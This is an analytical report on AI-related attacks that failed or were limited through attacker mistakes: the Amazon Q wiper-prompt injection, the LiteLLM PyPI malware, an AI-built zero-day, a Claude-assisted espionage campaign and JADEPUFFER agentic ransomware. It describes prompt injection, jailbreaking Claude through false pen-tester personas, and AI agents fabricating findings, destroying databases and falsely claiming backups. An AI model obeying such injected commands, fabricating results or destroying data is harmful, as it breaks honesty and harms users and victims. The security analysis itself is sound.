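# AI-Assisted Attacks That Fail Through the Attacker's Own Mistakes, and How to Count Them in Risk Estimates

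## What counts as a near miss, and what stopped the attack

Some attacks that use AI models or target AI products do little or no damage. Sometimes a defence stops the attack, as when a filter blocks a request or a monitoring team notices an intruder. In other cases, the attack fails because the attacker, or the AI model the attacker relied on, made a mistake. The public record includes such failures in both cyberattacks and biological plots. They complicate risk estimates because a low count of damaging attacks can reflect either strong defences or clumsy attackers, who can learn from their mistakes.

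One well-documented case from July 2025 involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. It can work as an agent, meaning an AI model that takes actions through software tools, reads the results and decides the next step. Programmers can add it to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software, through a free extension. As Toulas reported in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), an intruder added text to the extension's public source code on 13 July, instructing the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon did not notice, and on 17 July it released the altered code as version 1.84.0.

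The extension had more than 964,000 installations, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). That figure counts every installation since the extension first appeared on Microsoft's marketplace, so it is a poor estimate of how many people received version 1.84.0. Amazon's bulletin on the case doesn't include the number of recipients.

No known wipe followed. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), issued on 23 July and revised two days later, reports that staff inspected the malicious code and concluded that it had gone out with the extension "but was unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error", a mistake in the grammar of the code. They traced the intrusion to an access token, a kind of digital key, with wider permissions than it should have had. The company's first account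 described an "attempted" code modification. As iTnews noted in *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*, only the later version acknowledged that the code had reached users' systems.

### Definitions

An *attempt* is an attack that someone has begun to carry out, whatever its outcome. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, or that caused far less than it could have. A *defence* is a measure taken to prevent, detect or limit an attack, such as a filter, a code review or a monitoring team. An *attacker error* is a mistake by the attacker, or by a tool or model the attacker relies on, that changes the outcome of an attempt. *Accidental safety* is harm avoided because of attacker error or weak capability rather than a defence.

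Official vocabularies draw their lines in other places. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), divide events by whether harm occurred. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health;
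- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, and Perset and Aranda explicitly count near misses as hazards. The Amazon Q attack is therefore a hazard under their definitions, provided Amazon is right that nobody lost anything. But the OECD's hazard category doesn't match "near miss" exactly. An attack that destroyed one user's files but could have destroyed a hundred thousand users' files is an OECD incident because harm occurred, and it is also a near miss because far more harm could have occurred.

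The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near harms that involve AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played an important causal part. An event counts as near harm only if the system helped to create a chain of events that could readily have produced harm, and something external to the system prevented it. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is built in. The guide gives four examples of this rule, none of which has an attacker's mistake as the external factor.

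In aviation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns someone. An aviation "incident" is therefore close to what the OECD calls a "hazard". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, the month of the Amazon Q case. Their working definition covers both harm events and near misses.

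### Four reasons an attempt may do no harm

Apart from the database's rule on safeguards, these definitions depend only on whether harm occurred. The reason harm did not occur matters a great deal for a forecast.

| Reason | Example | Bearing on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A defence worked | A reviewer rejects malicious code before release | The same defence may stop other attackers |
| The attacker erred | The malicious code contains a mistake and fails | The protection ends when an attacker gets it right |
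| Chance intervened | A user happens to be on holiday while the altered software is on offer | Nobody can count on a repeat |
| The attacker held back | An intruder with full access leaves only a message | The outcome depends on who finds the same opening next |

Accidental safety covers attacks that fail because the attacker makes a mistake or is not capable enough. It excludes cases where victims escape harm through luck or the attacker's restraint, even though no defence protected them, because an analyst cannot learn anything about the attacker's skill from those cases.

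To separate the four factors, an analyst can ask of each one whether harm would have followed if it had been absent and the others had stayed the same. If so, that factor prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor use a similar test for a different purpose. They ask whether a harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system.

In one of their examples, a scammer uses a cloned voice to deceive a victim, who is about to transfer money when a bank employee steps in. If the employee were removed and the scam and the victim's belief stayed the same, the money would be sent, so by this test the employee prevented the loss. The test cannot determine whether that was a defence or chance, which depends on why the employee stepped in. The bank may have trained its staff to look for such transfers, or the employee may have happened to overhear a telephone call.

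The test can also mislead when two barriers would each have been enough to stop the attack. Suppose a piece of malicious code is broken, and a filter would have blocked it anyway. The attack would still fail if only the code were fixed or only the filter were switched off, so neither barrier seems to have mattered. An analyst can avoid this mistake by removing both barriers and then restoring them one at a time. This shows that the filter would have stopped the attack even without the attacker's error, which makes the failed attack weaker evidence of danger than it first appeared.

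### Applying the test to Amazon Q

Any checks Amazon applied before release had failed by 17 July, so they did not stop the attack. Detection after release is a more likely explanation, but the published dates conflict. Toulas reported that security researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that a clean version, 1.85.0, followed the next day. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public logs of the code repository to date the fix much earlier. According to those logs, version 1.84.0 came out at 20:29 UTC on 17 July, a correction removed the malicious addition late on 18 July, and version 1.85.0 came out at 03:58 UTC on 19 July. Three people reviewed the correction, more than was usual for the project. Time-stamped logs are better evidence than a press chronology. If they are right, someone on the project had found the problem more than four days before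 the news outlet 404 Media broke the story.

The correction was a defence of a sort and could have limited the damage, but only the syntax error prevented it. Without the correction, the broken code would have sat on more machines for longer and still done nothing. If the code had worked, a destructive instruction would have been live on users' computers for about 31 hours before the clean version appeared, and for longer on any machine that did not update. OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, credits "safeguards" with preventing the damage, which is wrong on this evidence.

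It is harder to say how much harm would have followed. *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's public catalogue of software flaws, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adds a detail that AWS's bulletin lacks. The injected code did start when a user opened the extension, but the syntax error then blocked its call to a second Amazon program, the command-line version of Q. This probably explains why Amazon maintained that the code had not executed, while some users, according to Toulas and later *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025), said they had seen it run without damage.

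It also means that the instruction never reached the AI model, so nobody learned whether the model would have obeyed a plainly destructive request. A refusal would have been a second barrier. Users who lacked the command-line program were presumably safe either way.

Outside judgements of the danger vary accordingly. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* rated the actual risk from the code as low. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told ReversingLabs that AWS had been fortunate, that the case was "essentially a near miss", and that the harm could have been catastrophic had the code run. These views are compatible, since 404 Media was judging the code as it shipped and Ellis was judging the same code without its defect. Whether the harm would have been catastrophic still depends on whether the model would have followed the instructions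 and on how many users were exposed, and neither is public. Since the release had already reached users, it seems fair to expect that working code would have seriously harmed at least some of them. A fuller answer would give the conditional probability of harm, which is the chance that an event would have ended in serious harm, given how far it had already gone.

### Error or restraint

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the outcome to "an accidental payload defect" and not to any principled limit on what the agent could destroy. The paper is right to rule out such a limit as the cause, but the defect may not have been accidental. The person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that the wiper was "designed to be defective", as a warning, to see whether Amazon would publicly admit to poor security.

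If that is true, the attacker made no error, and the case moves from the second row of the table to the fourth. It is still a near miss, but it no longer counts as accidental safety. The test now removes the intruder's restraint instead of an error, which means imagining a different intruder with the same access rather than the same intruder with one line of code corrected. The risk then depends on how many other people could have found the way in and what they would have wanted. At least one other group did find it. In a companion bulletin on the underlying weakness, AWS (2025) thanked researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences for working with the company on it, and The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* reported that several attackers appeared to know of it.

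There is some support for the intruder's story. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told The Stack that the attack was sophisticated. The intruder had studied how Amazon built its software, disguised the change as routine work and chosen a quiet day. The argument is that someone that careful was unlikely to make a syntax error, and that someone who wanted to cause damage would not have made such a public fuss. The Stack called the error "likely intentional".

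The care taken over delivering the attack is weaker evidence than it seems that the syntax error was deliberate. Skilled programmers often make syntax errors, and someone careful about the delivery may be careless about the contents. The hacker also had a reason to claim the error was intentional, since that would make a failed crime look like a planned protest. Corey Quinn, who writes about Amazon's cloud business at Last Week in AWS, warned that the hacker was "not exactly a reliable narrator". The menacing text doesn't settle whether the attack was real, because a stunt meant to embarrass Amazon would also have needed a frightening instruction.

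Outsiders have little other evidence. A broken line of code looks the same whether its author broke it deliberately or not. Earlier drafts, test runs or a message to a third party before the release could show intent, but none of these is public. Part of the repository's history is also gone. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting traces of the intruder's activity, and Bargury was still asking when the intruder had obtained the token and what it had given access to.

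The hacker claimed to have first gained access through a request at the end of June, made from "a random account with no existing access", according to a 404 Media report quoted by Zenity Labs. Zenity Labs searched the June archive and found nothing, but that doesn't prove much because it searched under the account name that the hacker used in July.

Quinn also doubted Amazon's statement that it had confirmed there was no effect on customers' resources, because Amazon could not have inspected its customers' computers, where any record of deletions would have been. The objection is weaker now than on 23 July, when Quinn wrote and the reason for the failure was still unclear. If the syntax error blocked the call on every machine, reading the code is enough to confirm that the attack deleted nothing.

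Outside researchers later found a similar weakness in some of Amazon's code repositories, and the company published a bulletin about it in 2026. By Amazon's account, which OffSeq's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* reproduces, the researchers proved their access by submitting an empty change to one repository and promptly told the company. AWS (2026) reported that it had audited its logs and found no sign that anyone else had used the weakness. The researchers' restraint can be verified, because the empty change could do no harm and they reported the problem promptly. The intruder of July 2025, by contrast, left a destructive text in place, let Amazon ship it and talked to a news outlet. Amazon Q therefore belongs under either attacker error or restraint. The published evidence is not enough to tell which, but it does rule out a defence as what prevented the harm.

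### What the severity score measures

The NVD entry describes the injected code as "inert" and lists a severity score of 5.1 out of 10, or "medium". Amazon assigned that score itself, and NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, has not added one. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the copy that Spain's national cybersecurity institute keeps, also lists a score of 4.0, again medium, under an older version of the scale.

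Amazon's score is based on no loss of confidentiality, no loss of availability and a low loss of integrity. A working wiper would have scored very differently on availability, because it would have deleted files. The score therefore describes the code with the mistake in it, which is sensible for a customer deciding how urgently to update.

The medium rating is a poor measure of what the intruder's access allowed. The intruder could put material of their choosing into an official Amazon release, and Bargury thought a backdoor could have reached every developer who used the affected tools. Amazon's companion bulletin on the access weakness lists the same vulnerability number, so anyone who looks it up finds a medium rating and the word "inert". An analyst who sorted the year's vulnerabilities by severity would have little reason to examine this one.

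## Cyberattacks exposed or broken by the attackers' own mistakes

The faulty code in Amazon Q kept a destructive instruction from reaching the AI model. The effects of mistakes in three later attacks were less clear-cut. In an espionage campaign in September 2025, an AI model repeatedly gave the attackers false information, but they still broke into several organisations. In March 2026, a fault in a piece of malware crashed a victim's laptop and led to the malware's discovery, but by then the malware had probably stolen passwords and keys from many other machines. Two months later, Google described an AI-built attack tool that contained a made-up severity score, and some accounts said the criminals' errors had saved their targets.

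### The crash that gave away the LiteLLM malware

LiteLLM is a free software package that lets a program send requests to AI models from many companies. Programmers can install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of software written in Python. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts LiteLLM's usual traffic at 15 to 20 million installations a week. Installing other software that depends on LiteLLM also installs LiteLLM automatically, so people can have it on their machines without having chosen it.

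On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI, bypassing the company's normal release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that the company used when preparing releases and that attackers had already compromised. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a criminal group known as TeamPCP claimed responsibility. The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. It also tried to install a back door and to spread through groups of linked servers.

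Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI research company FutureSearch, found it. The times below come from FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), except the first, which Dholakia and Jaff gave on LiteLLM's behalf in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | A plugin in McMahon's code editor downloads 1.82.8 |
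| 11:07 | The malware begins to install a back door |
| 11:09 | McMahon forces the frozen laptop to restart |
| 11:13 | McMahon starts to investigate with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent |
| 11:40 | They identify the malware |
| 11:58 | McMahon confirms that PyPI is still distributing it and emails PyPI |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning |

The laptop froze because the malware kept starting new copies of itself, until about 11,000 processes were running. The copying served no purpose for a thief who wanted to go unnoticed, and FutureSearch's first disclosure, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), called it a bug in the malware.

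A crash alone doesn't identify malware, though, and this one was nearly mistaken for an ordinary fault. Claude Code's first diagnosis was that the suspicious activity "is not malware" but a runaway session of Claude Code itself. Its later diagnosis was an automatic update of the code editor. McMahon, who had photographed the screen before restarting, kept asking and typed in a fragment of text from the photograph, which Claude Code eventually matched to a file inside LiteLLM. FutureSearch wrote that it had taken "some healthy skepticism" to get Claude to look for malice. A less persistent victim might have restarted the machine without finding the malware.

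### The version without the fault

The crash came from a file in version 1.82.8 that started automatically with Python. LiteLLM says the other poisoned version lacked this file, though both carried malicious code in the component that runs the company's gateway.

Version 1.82.7 therefore gives a rough idea of how the same thieves fared without the fault. It had been on PyPI for 79 minutes when McMahon sent the email about 1.82.8, and PyPI had received no earlier report about either version. FutureSearch's disclosure originally named only 1.82.8, and the company added 1.82.7 at 12:30. So the fault in 1.82.8, which the attackers released 13 minutes after 1.82.7, exposed both versions.

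### How long it lasted and what it took

Published accounts differ on how long the malware was available. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* put it at 46. PyPI, which quarantined it, counted 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload, with the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes.

PyPI's figures are the reliable ones. Counting from 10:39, they put the first report at 11:58 and the quarantine at about 13:11. The time of the first report matches FutureSearch's timeline, in which McMahon emailed PyPI at 11:58. McMahon had just downloaded a fresh copy and found the malware still in it, which would have been impossible if the quarantine had begun after 40 or 46 minutes.

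The download figures differ for the same reason. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reported Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in the supposed 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period. Hnyk's figures give about 1,000 downloads a minute and PyPI's about 800, so the two are broadly compatible. Neither is a count of victims, because automated systems can download the same package repeatedly for one company. However, a single infected build server can hold keys to much of a company's business.

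Some defences did work. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version. The malware never reached the rest, which requested a particular version or were otherwise limited to older ones. LiteLLM reported that customers who ran its official container image, a ready-made copy of the software, escaped for this reason. But FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, and 88 per cent of them would have accepted the poisoned versions. PyPI's system for reporting malware drew 13 reports and led PyPI to stop the distribution, 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first report.

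Nobody has published a count of the stolen credentials. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed either version to treat all credentials on the affected machine as compromised. An exact count would be hard to make. On McMahon's laptop, Claude Code listed login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords as probably stolen, but could not confirm that they had left the machine before it froze. The back door failed because the forced restart left its file empty. The company's linked servers were also clean, but the crash may not be the reason, because the code for spreading to them was written for a different operating system. FutureSearch described the damage to itself as minimal and said that no user data had leaked.

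The evidence of *realized harm*, meaning damage that a real person or organisation suffered, is better for TeamPCP's wider run of attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the group had taken cloud keys and code-repository tokens from its victims and made money from them through ransomware and extortion gangs. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, worked on numerous cases. These attacks also involved Trivy and other projects, so it isn't possible to say how much of the loss came through LiteLLM. But the working credential-stealing software was downloaded more than 119,000 times, so it would be very surprising if none of the loss did.

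### Karpathy's two claims

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the attack a "software horror" in a post on X that KOCPC reproduced. He also argued that without the attackers' mistake, the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer and done much more damage, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information*. The security company Trend Micro agreed, writing "We got lucky" and saying that better programmers would still be quietly stealing secrets.

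The malware probably would have lasted longer without the crash, but it is hard to say how much longer. Attackers also poisoned telnyx, another Python package, after the Trivy break-in. PyPI's report mentions no crash there, yet the first report of the malware arrived after 1 hour and 45 minutes, only 26 minutes later than for LiteLLM, and the quarantine came after 3 hours and 42 minutes. If LiteLLM's malware had stayed up that long and been downloaded at the same rate, it would have gained about 55,000 more downloads, roughly half as many again. One extra day would have added over a million. The comparison is loose, because the two packages have different users and people who know about one attack may look harder for the next. But it suggests that security researchers can find this kind of malware within hours without help from a crash, and that the mistake may have prevented less harm than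 Karpathy and Trend Micro supposed.

According to a machine-written digest of a video about the attack, published on the site YouTube Summaries, Karpathy also attributed the failure to "vibe coding", letting an AI model write software without checking it carefully. The digest calls this unconfirmed, and little evidence supports it. FutureSearch's engineer examined the malware closely and described a bug, but did not suggest that a model had written it. Google's report gives more reason for doubt, because its analysts looked for AI authorship elsewhere in the report and listed the signs when they found them. They discussed LiteLLM as an attack on AI software, but listed no such signs for TeamPCP's malware.

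The fault does not show whether an AI model wrote the malware, since people were writing programs that accidentally multiplied long before AI models could write any. The LiteLLM attack is therefore a good example of attacker error, but a poor example of an AI model's error protecting its user's victims. The documented use of AI was on the defenders' side, where Claude Code first misdiagnosed the malware and then helped to find it.

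The luck did not help LiteLLM for long. LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "security"* (2026) records that on 21 October 2026 the company's own release system built, signed and published another malicious version. It contained malware that steals credentials and loads tools for controlling a machine remotely. LiteLLM had tightened its security after March, and later explained why those changes had not prevented a second compromise.

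### Google's zero-day and the invented score

On 11 May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had, for the first time, found criminals with a *zero-day* exploit that it believed AI had helped to build. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Several cybercrime groups planned to use this one on a large scale against a popular web-based program for managing computer systems. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check that many services make after a user enters a password. The attackers still needed a valid username and password for each target, which limits the damage the exploit could have done by itself.

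Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, although it did not believe the model was its own Gemini. The evidence was in the code, which had long tutorial-style notes, detailed help menus and a textbook layout. The notes included a severity score that the model had made up, the same kind of score as the 5.1 that Amazon gave the Amazon Q flaw.

Several accounts attribute potential victims' escape from harm partly or wholly to the attackers' errors. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that errors in the criminals' implementation "likely interfered with successful use". Notebookcheck's *Google identifies first AI-developed zero-day exploit* (2026) went further, saying that mistakes in execution had "saved a lot of potential victims". The invented score is the only specific mistake most accounts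 mention, so a reader could easily conclude that it caused the attack to fail.

Google's report does not support that conclusion. The score was in the explanatory notes, which don't affect how the program runs, so a false number there would not make the exploit fail. Google wrote that the script enables its user to get past the second check, and mentioned no fault in how it worked. The company wrote of the campaign that its "proactive counter discovery may have prevented its use". It used almost the same words in a short summary, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The claim about implementation errors may have come from a briefing, but it appears in neither document.

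The score also does not seem to have led Google to the attackers. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told CyberScoop (*Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*) that the score and other oddities had tipped Google off to the use of AI. Google already had the code when it drew that conclusion. Fortune (2026) likewise reports that Google found signs of an AI model as it traced the hackers' footprints. There is no evidence that the score did more than help reveal AI's role in writing the exploit.

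Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* makes a more careful case for attacker error. It argues that the model did the hard part well, by finding a real flaw of a kind that automated scanners tend to miss, and that the operation broke down when the criminals built the exploit, because they trusted a script that still looked like a tutorial. The first claim fits Google's report, although CyberScoop reported that Google had not yet determined whether AI found the flaw or only built the exploit. The second does not follow, because untidy code can still work. Leaving teaching notes in an attack tool is careless, but nothing public shows that these criminals lost any targets because of it.

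As far as anyone outside Google can tell, a defence protected the targets. Google told the software's maker about the flaw, worked to disrupt the operation, and informed the police. The maker has since fixed the flaw. Fortune reported that Google acted before the attack caused any damage. Google's own wording, "may have prevented", is a little less firm and leaves open the possibility that the campaign would have failed anyway.

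If SiliconANGLE is right that the exploit was also faulty, the attack faced two barriers. The fix closes the flaw to every attacker, however good their tools, so it would have been enough on its own. It is far less certain that the errors alone would have been enough, because a group with time to spare can try again. An analyst should therefore record the case as stopped by a defence, with a note that attacker error may have contributed.

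Google withheld how it found the exploit. If the criminals had carelessly left it where Google could find it, a mistake would have exposed the campaign after all, though quite a different mistake from the one in the popular accounts.

### The espionage campaign that Claude slowed down

The third case ended with successful break-ins. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, noticed a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group's first targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

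The operators got around Claude's safety training by pretending to work for legitimate security companies that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from surveying networks to sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

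According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Anthropic gave no figure for the false leads or the hours they wasted, but two worked examples in its report suggest a limit on how long the attackers spent checking. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude works on a stolen database for two to six hours and needs five to twenty minutes of human attention. If these examples are typical, either the checking was lighter than Anthropic's description implies or the attackers' tools did much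 of it. An invented password wastes fairly little of an attacker's time, since it fails as soon as someone tries it. An exaggerated finding probably wastes more, because a person has to read it and judge whether it matters.

Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but didn't name the victims. It wrote that the attackers had reached major technology companies and government agencies. At one technology company, Claude searched internal databases, extracted information and sorted it by intelligence value. The operators also appear to have passed continuing access to other teams, so the harm may have outlasted the campaign that Anthropic saw.

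Anthropic did not explain why the attacks failed against the other targets, which were most of the 30. The targets' own security may have kept the attackers out, or the campaign may have ended before the attackers got far. Nobody can tell how much each cause contributed, so it would be a mistake to count these targets as organisations that Claude's errors saved.

The campaign ended because Anthropic detected it, eventually, which the company attributed to the sustained nature of the attack. Over the following ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It did not credit the invented results with exposing the attackers. Those results were a nuisance to the operators, but to an outside observer a false report to an operator looks much like a true one.

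Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned how autonomous the campaign was, and the company gave them little evidence to test the claim with. Its report names no victims and includes no technical traces that other defenders could compare with their own records. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent rests on the speed, number and pattern of requests. These can show that a machine sent the requests, since no person could type several a second. They are weaker evidence of how much human skill went into the campaign, because the operators had built the surrounding system beforehand and that work would not show up in the request rate.

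Anthropic's admission about invented results is easier to believe, because the company had access to the conversations and the admission weakens its own headline claim of a largely autonomous attack. Anthropic was also describing a failing in its own product, although in this setting a failing is partly good news for the company. The evidence is good enough to conclude that the errors happened and caused the operators some trouble, but only Anthropic could say how much.

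### Stopping, exposing and slowing

Mistakes can reduce harm in different ways, which affects what an analyst should count. If an attack does damage steadily, the total is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by the attack's duration. A mistake that *stops* the attack prevents all damage, or any further damage if some has already been done. One that *exposes* the attack shortens its duration, and one that *slows* it lowers the rate. A mistake can also add to the damage, as one did in the JADEPUFFER attack.

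A mistake that exposes an attack does little good unless somebody acts on it. If PyPI had ignored McMahon's email, the crash would have protected hardly anyone beyond the people whose machines froze. Without the crash, PyPI could still have quarantined the malware but would probably have learned of it later. The accidental safety in this case is the harm the malware would have done in that extra time, so the comparison with telnyx matters more than the total number of downloads. A defence was also partly responsible for that safety, and the same mistake would have prevented much less harm in a package that nobody was watching.

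How protective a mistake appears also depends on whether an analyst looks at one machine or at all users. On McMahon's laptop, the fault stopped one part of the attack by interrupting the installation of a back door. Across all of LiteLLM's users, it only exposed the attack. An analyst who recorded the laptop alone would overstate how much the mistake protected users, while one who looked only at the 119,000 downloads might miss that it had protected anyone directly.

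A mistake that slows an attack is the hardest to measure because it leaves no obvious event. The attack continues and partly succeeds, and the harm avoided consists of break-ins the attackers never had time to attempt. To estimate that harm for the 2025 campaign, an analyst would need to know how many of Claude's claims were false, how long the operators took to reject them, and what they would have done with the time. If the operators had other work to do while Claude was running, even many false claims might have slowed them very little.

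Mistakes that expose, slow or stop an attack also leave the attacker in different positions afterwards. An attacker who is exposed usually loses the way in, because defenders who find an attack can close the opening it used. An attacker who is only slowed can go on as before with more checking. When a mistake stops an attack without anyone noticing, the attack does the least immediate harm, but it may leave the most risk for later because the victim has no reason to close the opening.

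## When an attacker's mistake makes the damage worse

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that only someone with the right key can read them. The criminal then offers to sell the key. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026), an opinion piece, compares this to a burglar who changes the lock on a house and sells the owner the spare key. A criminal who loses the key has nothing to sell, but the victim's files stay encrypted.

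When a ransomware attacker loses the decryption key, the harm to the victim depends on what the victim would otherwise have done. The loss makes no difference to a company that can restore its files from backups, or to one that would never have paid. It harms a company that would have paid and recovered its data. If the ransom is $100,000 and the data would cost $500,000 to rebuild, the lost key raises that company's cost from $100,000 to $500,000, or to $600,000 if it pays before learning that the key is lost.

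| What happens | Criminal gains | Victim loses |
|---|---|---|
| The key works and the victim pays | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The criminal has lost the key, and the victim knows and refuses to pay | Nothing | $500,000 |
| The criminal has lost the key, and the victim pays without knowing | $100,000 | $600,000 |

The victim is worse off in both cases where the key is missing, while the criminal loses income only if victims find out.

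### An AI agent that discarded the key

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July, describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator behind the attack. The agent broke into a server running Langflow, a tool for building applications on AI models, and used it to reach a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

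The agent's code generated a random key and displayed it once, but didn't save it or send it anywhere. Clark concluded that the victim could not recover the records even by paying. That is probably right, though if anyone kept a log of the agent's session, it could still contain the key.

The lost key would have restored only the 1,342 records, because the agent also deleted their history without making an encrypted copy and then deleted entire databases. In a code comment, the agent described the databases' contents as already backed up to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. Because the comment was in the code and not in the ransom note, it looks more like a false statement by the model than a bluff aimed at the victim. Claude's false statements slowed the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign, but here a false statement may have made it easier for the agent to go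 ahead with the deletion.

The payment address may have been another mistake. It is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. It also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions, and whose owner has moved every deposit out immediately. Clark could not tell whether the model had made up the payment details or the operator controlled that wallet. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the operator did, because nobody can freely choose a Bitcoin address. If the model copied the address, a victim who paid would have sent the money to a stranger.

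### Which systems were real

Security companies often set up decoy servers to study attackers. Clark did not say which systems in this case were decoys, but some details suggest that the Langflow server was one. The agent saved a file "inside the jail" (a closed-off environment) and acted on text that someone had "planted" for it to find. The operator also got into the same server again in July through the same flaw, which a real company would probably have fixed by then.

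Clark called the database server a "production" server, meaning one in everyday use, and referred to its owner as the victim. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* noted that Sysdig did not name the victim. The agent most likely got in through a decoy and damaged a real company's data. If the database server was also a decoy, the attack caused no actual harm.

Sysdig is the only source on the damage, and its account rests on the instructions it captured from the agent. Clark did not mention examining the database server itself. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026), last updated on 18 October, says that no government agency or independent authority has confirmed the attack.

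### How much a person directed

OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), another machine-written entry in its incident monitor, goes too far in describing the attack as happening "without human intervention". Clark told CyberScoop that a person had set up the operation, provided the servers and chosen the victim. The agent also used a database administrator's password that it had not found during the attack. CyberScoop inferred that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in, although Clark wrote that its origin was unknown. The agent then worked through more than 600 steps without anyone at the keyboard.

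Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thought the coverage had overlooked the operator. In comments published in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Walton called the operator unskilled for letting a model encrypt a system without making sure that it stored the keys. Walton also faulted the operator for not providing their own Bitcoin address. The operator probably didn't provide one, but Sysdig could not confirm this.

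Others doubted that losing the key was a mistake. Muncaster (2026) wrote in *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* that mass destruction of data "appears to have been the aim". Insurance Journal suggested that the operator was rehearsing the break-in and left out the payment system because collecting money is the riskiest part. It argued that someone careless enough to forget payment would have been careless about the break-in too.

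The NotPetya attack of 2017 is a precedent for ransomware that was never meant to make money. It demanded Bitcoin from companies around the world, but even the attackers could not reverse the encryption. According to Insurance Journal, investigators eventually concluded that a state had deliberately disguised a destructive attack as ordinary crime.

The argument from carelessness is weak when an AI agent carries out the attack. A failed login produces an error that the agent can read and correct, and in one case it did so in 31 seconds. Discarding a key produces no error, so the problem appears only when a victim pays and asks for the data back, by which time the agent has finished. An agent can therefore be good at breaking in and bad at extortion without anyone having planned it.

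### The second campaign

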